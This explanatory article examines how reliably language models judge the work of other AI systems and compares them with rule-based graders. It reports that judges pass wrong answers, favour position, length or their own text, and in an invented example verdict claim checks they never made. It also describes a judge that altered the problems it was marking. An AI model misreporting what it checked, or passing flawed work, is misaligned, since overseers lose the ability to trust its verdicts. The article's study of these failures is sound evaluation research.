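# How reliable are language models as judges of reasoning, and when should fixed rules replace them?

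## What is an LLM judge, and how does it differ from a rule-based grader?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the work of another system. It reads a task and an answer, then returns a score, a ranking or a pass-or-fail verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use it to compare chatbots, check products before release and produce preference data for training other models. The main automatic alternative is a deterministic grader, a program that applies fixed rules and always returns the same verdict for the same answer, such as a script that runs code against tests.

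It is very hard to write a program that can tell a good travel article from a dull one, but anyone who can state the rules for a timetable can also write a script that checks them. Language models now grade both kinds of work, and most of the problems occur with work that a script could check.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge's prompt contains at least the task, the answer and instructions on what to look for. It may also contain a reference answer, known to be correct, or a marking scheme (often called a rubric) that lists what earns or loses points. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), lists three possible outputs: the result, an explanation of how the judge reached it, and feedback for improving the answer.

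*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the forms that most LLM judging takes. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score, which in this paper runs from 1 to 10. Either form can include a reference answer, and Zheng and colleagues used one for mathematics. Their standard prompts tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before the verdict. Because accuracy is only one of six criteria, these prompts are better suited to grading chat responses than proofs.

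In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six models make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison also measures only relative quality. A judge can correctly pick the less bad of two wrong timetables without establishing whether either is usable.

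*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies and describes other kinds of judges, including ones that check a text's facts against a reference or attach a safety label to an answer. Some of the studies use a panel, which combines the verdicts of several judges, or several runs of one judge, by majority vote or averaging.

### How the method began

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues named the approach of using language models to grade answers and made what they regarded as the first systematic study of it, though other groups had already tried it. The standard benchmarks of the time asked for short answers that a program could check. They could not effectively distinguish a raw language model from the version tuned for conversation, although users strongly preferred the tuned one. So the researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions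 in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to coding and mathematics. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

Zheng and colleagues then needed a way to mark the answers. Most of the questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, and they judged that writing a rule-based program to assess the replies would be "extremely challenging". Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, did not work either. People could mark the answers, but they were slow and cost $20 for every 20 questions. That left GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

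To test whether GPT-4 could stand in for human markers, the researchers collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes on them from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 compared the same answers. On the first part of each question, when both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human marker in 85% of cases, while two human markers agreed in 81%. When ties were included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans. The researchers also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 reversed its choice after the two answers swapped places. Random voting would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

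The narrower count became the better-known result. By that count, GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This fairly summarizes what the study measured, which was preference. Human markers chose the reply they liked better, and GPT-4 usually made the same choice. Whether GPT-4 could find a broken rule in an otherwise attractive answer was a separate question, and the paper's evidence on it was much less encouraging.

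The method spread quickly anyway. That same month LMSYS, the group behind the website, added a GPT-4-graded MT-Bench score to its public leaderboard, next to the ratings from human votes (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). According to *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), the 80% result and a few like it made automated marking credible, and researchers came to assume that judges who agree must have understood what they were judging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that there were hundreds of documented commercial deployments by 2026. The 21 judges it tested, some of them only weeks old, agreed with the MT-Bench voters about as often as GPT-4 had.

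Much of the appeal of LLM judges comes from their low cost and the explanation they give with each verdict, which Zheng and colleagues counted as a chief advantage. When a human marker disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the marker GPT-4's reasoning. Markers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 might help people judge better. That may be true, but for open questions nobody had an independent way to establish which side was right, so the results could also mean that GPT-4 was simply persuasive.

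### Graders that apply fixed rules

A deterministic grader checks an AI system's work against fixed rules. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* cites SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI systems real bug reports from popular software projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. For a system that books flights, the grader can check the database for the reservation instead of relying on the system's message that it made the booking. The guide lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of such graders. Their main weakness is brittleness, since they can fail a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language models handle free-form answers better, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Anthropic's developer documentation ranks grading by code as the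 fastest and most reliable method.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a rule-based tool that grades AI agents, meaning systems that act through searches and other software. It formally states the defining property of such a grader, which is that the score stays the same if the record of the agent's actions and the grader's configuration stay the same. A change in score between two versions of an agent must therefore come from the agent. In one of Flynt's cases, two LLM judges gave a plausible response at least 0.85 out of 1. The record showed that the agent had never opened the document on which its answer depended, and the rule-based score was 0. One case chosen by the tool's builder cannot establish how often such gaps occur. Flynt also notes that the tool cannot grade style, persuasion or creativity.

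A task is rule-constrained if stated rules determine which answers are correct. Examples include proofs, plans, timetables and the application of a statute, though statutes fit the definition less well because people argue about what the words require.

### Four talks in four slots

A small example is enough to show how the two kinds of grader can part ways. An organiser must place four talks, A, B, C and D, in slots 1 to 4, under these rules:

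- A must come before B.
- C may not be in slot 2.
- B may not come directly after A.
- D may not be last.

Four of the 24 possible orders obey every rule: A, D, B, C; A, D, C, B; C, A, D, B; and D, A, C, B. Suppose a model proposes A, C, D, B and explains: "placing C second separates A from B, so all the rules hold." A does come before B, B does not directly follow A, and D is third, but C is in slot 2, which the rules forbid. The error is hard to spot because C does help to separate A from B, as the explanation says.

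A judge that follows the explanation instead of the rules might respond like this:

> *This is an invented example of a verdict, not the output of a real model.* "The answer is correct. I checked the timetable against each of the four rules. Placing C second separates A from B, so B does not come directly after A, and D is not last. All the rules hold. Verdict: pass."

A short program that tests the four conditions would fail the timetable at once, whatever prose came with it.

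The mistake in A, C, D, B is a structural reasoning failure, which is an error in how an argument or solution is built, such as a broken rule or an invalid step, rather than one of style or detail. Professional writing can contain the same sort of error. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how language models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee found that some of the models' decisions named the wrong judicial panel and cited provisions that do not exist, in text that could pass for competent legal drafting.

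The invented verdict above shows a different mistake, which can be called "hallucinated agreement": the judge approves a wrong answer and reports checks it did not make or facts that are false. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The closest published idea is "evaluation hallucination", Li and colleagues' term for when a judge misdescribes the answer, invents flaws or alters the task. They cite a prototype judge, based on GPT-4o, that "solved" matching problems by changing the problems. A judge can also approve a bad answer without hallucinating, by overlooking a relevant rule. Song and colleagues showed judges a polished investment pitch for a tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, and neither mentioned that a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business.

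An LLM judge can accept a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly itself, as Zheng and colleagues found in the founding study of LLM judges. They gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, along with two chatbots' answers to whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Both chatbots had wrongly answered "false". GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and praised one for explaining a contradiction that did not exist, yet it answered correctly when the researchers asked it the question directly. In a problem about the price of some books, GPT-4 as judge correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, the wrong total in the answer it was marking. When asked the problem separately, it got the correct total of $280.

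The researchers tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it made this mistake in 6 trials, and in some of those its supposedly independent solution repeated the error from the answer. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference, it made the mistake in 3. Twenty trials with a model from 2023 are little evidence of a current judge's error rate, but they do show that GPT-4's ability to solve a problem was separate from its ability to notice that someone else had failed to solve it.

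### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes (one minus the true negative rate), and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it fails (one minus the true positive rate). In the example of the four talks, 20 of the 24 possible orders are wrong. A judge that passes the four correct orders and five of the wrong ones has a false acceptance rate of 5 in 20, or 25%, and a false rejection rate of zero. A program that accepts only the reference answer A, D, C, B has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it fails three of the four correct orders, a false rejection rate of 75%. Measuring either rate requires answers already known to be correct or wrong, so researchers often use planted errors, which are mistakes they put into correct answers to test whether a grader finds them.

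Plain agreement blends the two rates and includes some luck. The judge in this example gives the right verdict on 19 of the 24 orders, or 79%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The judge passes 9 of 24 orders and the true answer key passes 4, so pₑ is about 58%. Kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

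A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if that verdict is right. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Repeating a test exposes only random error. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, yet the rate at which it chose the first-placed answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Agreement between judges also does not guarantee that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, LLM judges agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators.

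A deterministic grader is perfectly reliable by definition, but its validity depends entirely on whether its author wrote the right rules. If a programmer typed "slot 3" instead of "slot 2" in the rule about C, the script would wrongly pass A, C, D, B on every run.

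## Why can a judge agree with people most of the time and still miss most errors?

Where most answers are correct, a judge can agree with people most of the time by approving nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in feedback on code. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on particular lines of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 pieces in all, and found about 7.5% of it invalid because it gave wrong advice or discussed code that was not in the student's program.

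Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid pieces got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them, including the veto by a minority of judges that the researchers propose. The judges missed this much even though each prompt contained the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and an instruction to identify the student's mistakes before marking anything. The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges more likely to accept it.

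Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from the first half of 2025.

### How a lenient judge flattens scores

Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct answers and catches 25% of wrong ones, in round figures. Given 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, it would pass 864 of the correct answers and catch 25 of the 100 wrong ones. It would be right 88.9% of the time, slightly less than the 90% it would score by passing every answer, and would miss three quarters of the errors.

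The same two rates determine the score that a system receives. If p is the true share of correct answers, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, then:

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

A system's score is the share of its answers that the judge passes, whether they are correct or wrong. With a judge that passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, a system that is right 70% of the time scores 89.7%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 85.5%. The 20-point gap in accuracy shrinks to about 4 points in the scores. A system that got everything wrong would still score 75%.

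A judge's errors shrink the true gap between two models by a factor of its true positive rate plus its true negative rate minus 1, which is 0.21 here. A developer would need about eleven times as many answers to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. In Jain and colleagues' data, the best of the six human-checked models gave valid feedback 95.4% of the time and the worst 86.5%, so a judge with these rates would measure a gap of less than 2 points. The judges also differed widely from each other. Their estimates for one model, Qwen Coder Plus, ran from 75.2% to 97.6%, compared with 92.8% from human checks.

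Shrinkage alone preserves the ranking only if the judge catches the same share of each system's errors. Jain and colleagues assume this when they estimate true quality from pass rates, and they acknowledge that the assumption is strong. Suppose a third system is right only 60% of the time, but its errors are so plausible that the judge catches just 10% of them. It would score 93.6% and rank above the system that is right 70% of the time.

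### Do newer judges miss fewer errors?

A judge can catch most errors in ordinary cases but miss most of them in hard ones. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones, which human annotators had labelled as successes or failures. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88.9% of the failures and accepted 91.1% of the successes. GPT-4o, from 2024, caught 69.0% of the failures. The researchers also picked out 284 harder recordings, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. On these, Claude Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the failures and GPT-4o only 17.2%. Failures made up 70% of the hard set, so a judge that labelled every recording a failure would have matched the best judge's accuracy.

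Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of that imbalance arose because 57% of the recordings were failures, which gave the judges more chances to accept something wrongly. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the mistakes made by three small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. The same caution applies there, because a share of mistakes, unlike a false acceptance rate, depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw.

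Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short science answers that contained some claims from a ten-item checklist and omitted others, often replacing an omitted claim with a similar-sounding sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

Judges are often lenient, but not always. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a judge of legal answers that agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all answers) and wrongly accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all answers). It typically erred by rejecting answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Every question came with an official answer, which may help to explain the strictness, because a judge can reject any answer that doesn't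 match the official one.

| Judge | Task | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 judges, 2025 | Feedback on student code | over 75% | under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on student code | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | Computer tasks, all | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | Computer tasks, hard | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer tasks, all | 11.1% | 8.9% |
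| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer tasks, hard | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Checklist claims | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Judge of legal answers | Questions on statutes | 3.2% | 15.0% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the judges. Even for the same judge, results depend heavily on the material. In GPT-4o's two rows, the false acceptance rate more than doubles when the failures look like successes.

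### What kappa adds, and what it leaves out

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it helps reveal when a judge approves nearly everything. Kappa is zero for a judge that passes every answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge passes 939 and 900 are correct, so chance alone would produce 85.1% agreement. Actual agreement is barely higher, at 88.9%, and kappa is only 0.25.

For this reason, Norman and colleagues want developers to treat kappa, instead of plain agreement, as the main measure. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as the human marker in 84.9% of cases, an "exact match" score of 0.849. Its kappa was 0.511, the highest of all the judges. For every judge, the two figures differed by 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues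 call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the removal of chance agreement.

Chance agreement is too small to explain the whole gap between an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of about 0.70. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement falls to about 33% and kappa rises to 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 with three equally common labels would mean the judge agreed with people only about 67% of the time.

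The gap between exact match and kappa is probably due in part to how the paper treats ties. Its exact match excludes every comparison that the human marker called a tie, but its discussion of kappa assumes three labels, including ties. The two numbers therefore seem to cover different sets of comparisons, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. GPT-4's results from 2023 fit this explanation well. Zheng and colleagues found that its agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when ties were counted, and 66% agreement on three balanced labels gives a kappa of 0.49. On this reading, roughly half of the "deflation" comes from including ties and half from removing chance agreement.

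Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in the other evidence. RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, marks one answer in each pair as better, so it has no ties. There Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.91 expected with two balanced labels. In their review of medical judges, Li and colleagues mention a study that found 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

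A kappa of about 0.5 on MT-Bench is also less bad than it sounds. The 63% agreement between human markers in 2023, ties included, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45. People often disagree about which of two chat replies is better, or whether either is, and this limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

Kappa can also mislead. It treats passing a wrong answer and failing a correct one as equally bad. Suppose half of the answers are correct. A judge that passes all of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones has a kappa of 0.6, and so does a judge that fails all of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. Only the second would be safe to use for keeping errors out. Kappa is also unreliable when most items get the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two sets of ratings for summaries of legal issues, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one criterion even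 though the ratings were identical in 78.6% of cases. Almost all of the ratings were the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the actual agreement.

Comparing two systems by a judge's scores alone can show a difference between equally good systems, even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested how often this happens. The risk stayed high for scores on a rating scale even when agreement reached 0.90. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement, measured by kappa, reduced the risk but did not remove it.

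Some statistics don't require correct labels, but they are even less informative about the judge. One of them, KR-20, comes from educational testing and measures whether the items on a test tend to vary together. Zhu calculated it for his checklists and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the true answers, so a perfect grader would have scored almost the same. In his simulations, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

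### Choosing the answer people like and choosing the correct one

MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. They took hard questions with known answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When it got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired one correct answer with one wrong answer, which produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so differences in style gave judges little help in identifying the correct one.

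GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of the pairs when the prompt asked it to work out its own answer first, and in 50.9% with a simpler prompt. The best judge in the original study, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. The scoring was strict because Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. The test was also especially hard for GPT-4o, which had written the answers. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

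By April 2026, newer models scored much higher. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.964 on JudgeBench (kappa 0.841) and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.956 (kappa 0.875). The researchers used more lenient scoring than the original, so these results should be compared with the 0.667 they found for GPT-4o. The improvement is about 30 percentage points over two years of model releases. They also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best scores may understate what these models can do.

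On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, the same two models were less than 2 points apart, at 0.832 for GPT-4o and 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini was far better at picking the correct answer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures how well judges identify correct answers.

JudgeBench does not fully test judges on rule-constrained tasks, because each pair contains exactly one correct answer and the judge only has to decide which answer is more likely to be right. A score of 96% on pairs therefore does not mean that the judge would accept only 4% of wrong answers when grading them one at a time.

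### Favouring the first answer

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A researcher has to swap the two answers to detect it, because repeating the question with the answers in the same order will not reveal it.

Norman and colleagues found two judges that were very repeatable but had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge they tested, reversed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a repeatability of 0.988, reversed 12.2% and 21.9%. They reported that the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those differences look too large given the reversal rates. If the judge always picks a winner, reversals on 18.9% of pairs can move the first answer's share by at most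 9.5 points. Either the calculation included ties or the true bias is about half the reported size. In both cases, the reversals are enough to show that the judges have a position bias.

The typical judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, which suggests that position matters most when a judge cannot tell the answers apart. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that did best on JudgeBench, reversed about 2% of their verdicts there, fewer than on MT-Bench.

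Stronger models show less position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. Claude-v1 made the same choice both times in only 23.8% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 65%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly ever changed a verdict when the answers were swapped.

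### Favouring the longer answer

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and put the reworded items in front of the originals, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

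In 2026 Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that the problem has shrunk substantially over two generations of models, but they warn against extending the result to other tasks and prompts.

Other studies support a more modest version of that conclusion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and scored each judge's preference for the longer version, with zero as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44. For the last two, Norman and colleagues had measured correlations between length and verdict of only 0.0025 and 0.0011. The tests differ, but it is hard to see how a judge that clearly prefers padded answers could show almost no correlation. One possible explanation is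 that Norman and colleagues pooled verdicts from both answer orders. If their program did not track which answer came first, any preference for length would have cancelled out.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news and other articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The correlation with length was 0.25, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of this preference for longer summaries may be good judgment, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. When *Judging the Judges* cut material from complete answers, each of its five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

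A judge's verdict depends more on what the extra words appear to contribute than on how many there are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared terse answers with versions that added an authoritative-sounding clause containing no information. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version every time, but it marked answers down when the added text was obvious filler. The strongest of the study's 15 judges were close to neutral.

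## Why does a judge approve an answer that reads well but breaks the rules?

A judge may approve a timetable that breaks the rules because it cannot work out the right answer, or because it can but still bases its verdict on the wording of the explanation. It may also fail to apply the marking scheme, or favour text that resembles its own writing. Researchers have tested all four causes, some much better than others. The causes overlap, because a judge that cannot solve a problem has little except the wording on which to base its verdict.

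### The judge does not know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with unambiguous answers, including one about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

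The judges marked the answers without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a correct answer written by a person as the reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the experts and three of the judges when each judge marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | The judge's own attempt | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
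| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judge's agreement with the experts almost vanished on questions the judge had got wrong. A correct reference answer restored it. Given one, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

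The reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human-written references to look the same but reach a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. Once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's own answers were correct, they worked nearly as well as human-written references (0.61 against 0.69). Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

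The split between solved and unsolved questions is weak evidence by itself, because questions a judge can't solve are probably harder to grade for other reasons too. Adding the reference is a better experiment because the questions and answers stayed the same. But a reference also makes the job easier, because the judge compares two answers instead of checking an argument. All five judges date from 2024, and a model that can answer more of the questions should have this problem less often.

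Missing knowledge can't fully explain these errors. As a judge, GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly itself, and in the founding study GPT-4 approved wrong answers to puzzles that it solved when asked directly.

### The answer contains cues that suggest quality

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program that should count the primes up to 300. It tests whether each number is divisible by 1, which every number is, so it rejects them all and prints 0. A judge correctly called the program wrong. When the researchers added a comment at the top attributing the program to a "code expert", the judge called it correct.

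The example is striking but not typical. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, and replaced the existing comments with their own. Comments that credited an expert had little effect on average. The comment "correct code" did far more damage, as the Python results show.

| Judge | Wrong programs passed, no comment | With a comment crediting an expert | With "correct code" |
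|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 18.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

Cues can also make a judge too strict. When a comment misstated the program's purpose, GPT-4o marked 40.2% of the correct Java programs as wrong, up from 13.5%.

Only the comment changed, so it must have caused the change in verdicts. The experiment doesn't show how often such cues mislead judges in practice, since few programmers label their work "correct code". The closest equivalent in an ordinary answer is probably a closing assurance, like the claim in the timetable example that all the rules hold. Fake citations may have a similar effect. *Can We Trust AI to Judge?*, a University of Notre Dame blog post, describes research presented in 2025 that lists 12 biases of LLM judges, including trust in answers with invented sources.

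It is less clear that judges mistake polish for correctness. When Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with random 24-letter strings, the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash passed rose from 36.5% to 48.2%. With six unused functions added, the share was 55.1%. They suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. The results also fit another explanation, that the clutter made errors harder to find and the judge passes whatever it cannot fault. The study's judges date from 2023 to early 2025.

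### The judge imitates marking

In their review of medical judges, Li and colleagues argue that judges "simulate what scoring behavior should look like" rather than reliably following the instructions in a marking scheme. They cite one judge that graded medical students leniently until it was prompted to be strict, and others that did poorly at detecting hallucinations, redundancy and even bad grammar in clinical summaries.

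Their example of a judge that changed the matching problems it was marking comes from *Examining Trustworthiness of LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in a Clinical Trial Design Benchmark*, a 2024 conference paper by Curran, Neehal, Murugesan and Bennett. The task appears to be the one in *CTBench* (2024), where models suggest which patient characteristics a clinical trial should record at the start. GPT-4o, as judge, receives the suggested list and the list the trial actually used. It must pair the matching items and report the unmatched items from each list.

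Every item should therefore appear exactly once in the judge's output. Course code from RPI, a university in New York State, counts the ways judges broke this rule on this kind of data. They could add items that were on neither list, drop items, or match the same item more than once. Each of these errors changes the problem, so the score no longer describes the answer the judge received. But a clerk copying long lists could make the same mistakes, so the example doesn't prove that the judge was only imitating the task.

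Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the final answer. They deleted a step, shuffled the steps, substituted a circular argument, or removed a fact from the problem that the solution relied on. Six models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions explained that such reasoning was flawed and included six graded examples. Any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

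The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 78.6% of the flaws, while GPT 5 detected 52.5% and GPT 5.4 detected 47.9%. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, so an inability to solve them does not explain most of the missed flaws. They also correctly graded about 92% of the sound solutions and about 96% of the solutions with wrong final answers.

The models caught most of the circular arguments and did worst on shuffled and missing steps. The instructions counted shuffled steps as an error even when every calculation was right, so the models failed to apply the marking scheme even where their mathematics was fine. A teacher might reasonably forgive such a solution, and the models' scores are low partly because the marking scheme didn't. We can't tell from the grades alone whether a model overlooked the instruction or noticed the fault and decided it didn't matter.

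### The judge prefers text like its own

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

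Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a designated one in both orders in 43.4% of pairs. Yang and colleagues measure self-preference as the difference between these rates, which is about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the designated answer in 42.2%. The researchers also report that more capable models are not reliably fairer.

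The "equally good" label is imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Some apparent self-preference could therefore be a model correctly judging that its own answer was better.

Another problem is that the baseline does not do what Yang and colleagues intended, which was to remove any general preference for a style. In a comparison of two other models' answers, either one can be the designated answer. Averaged over both choices, the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it favours. A model that favours bullet points and also writes them would therefore register as self-preferring even if it did not recognise its own text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers, and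 on the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

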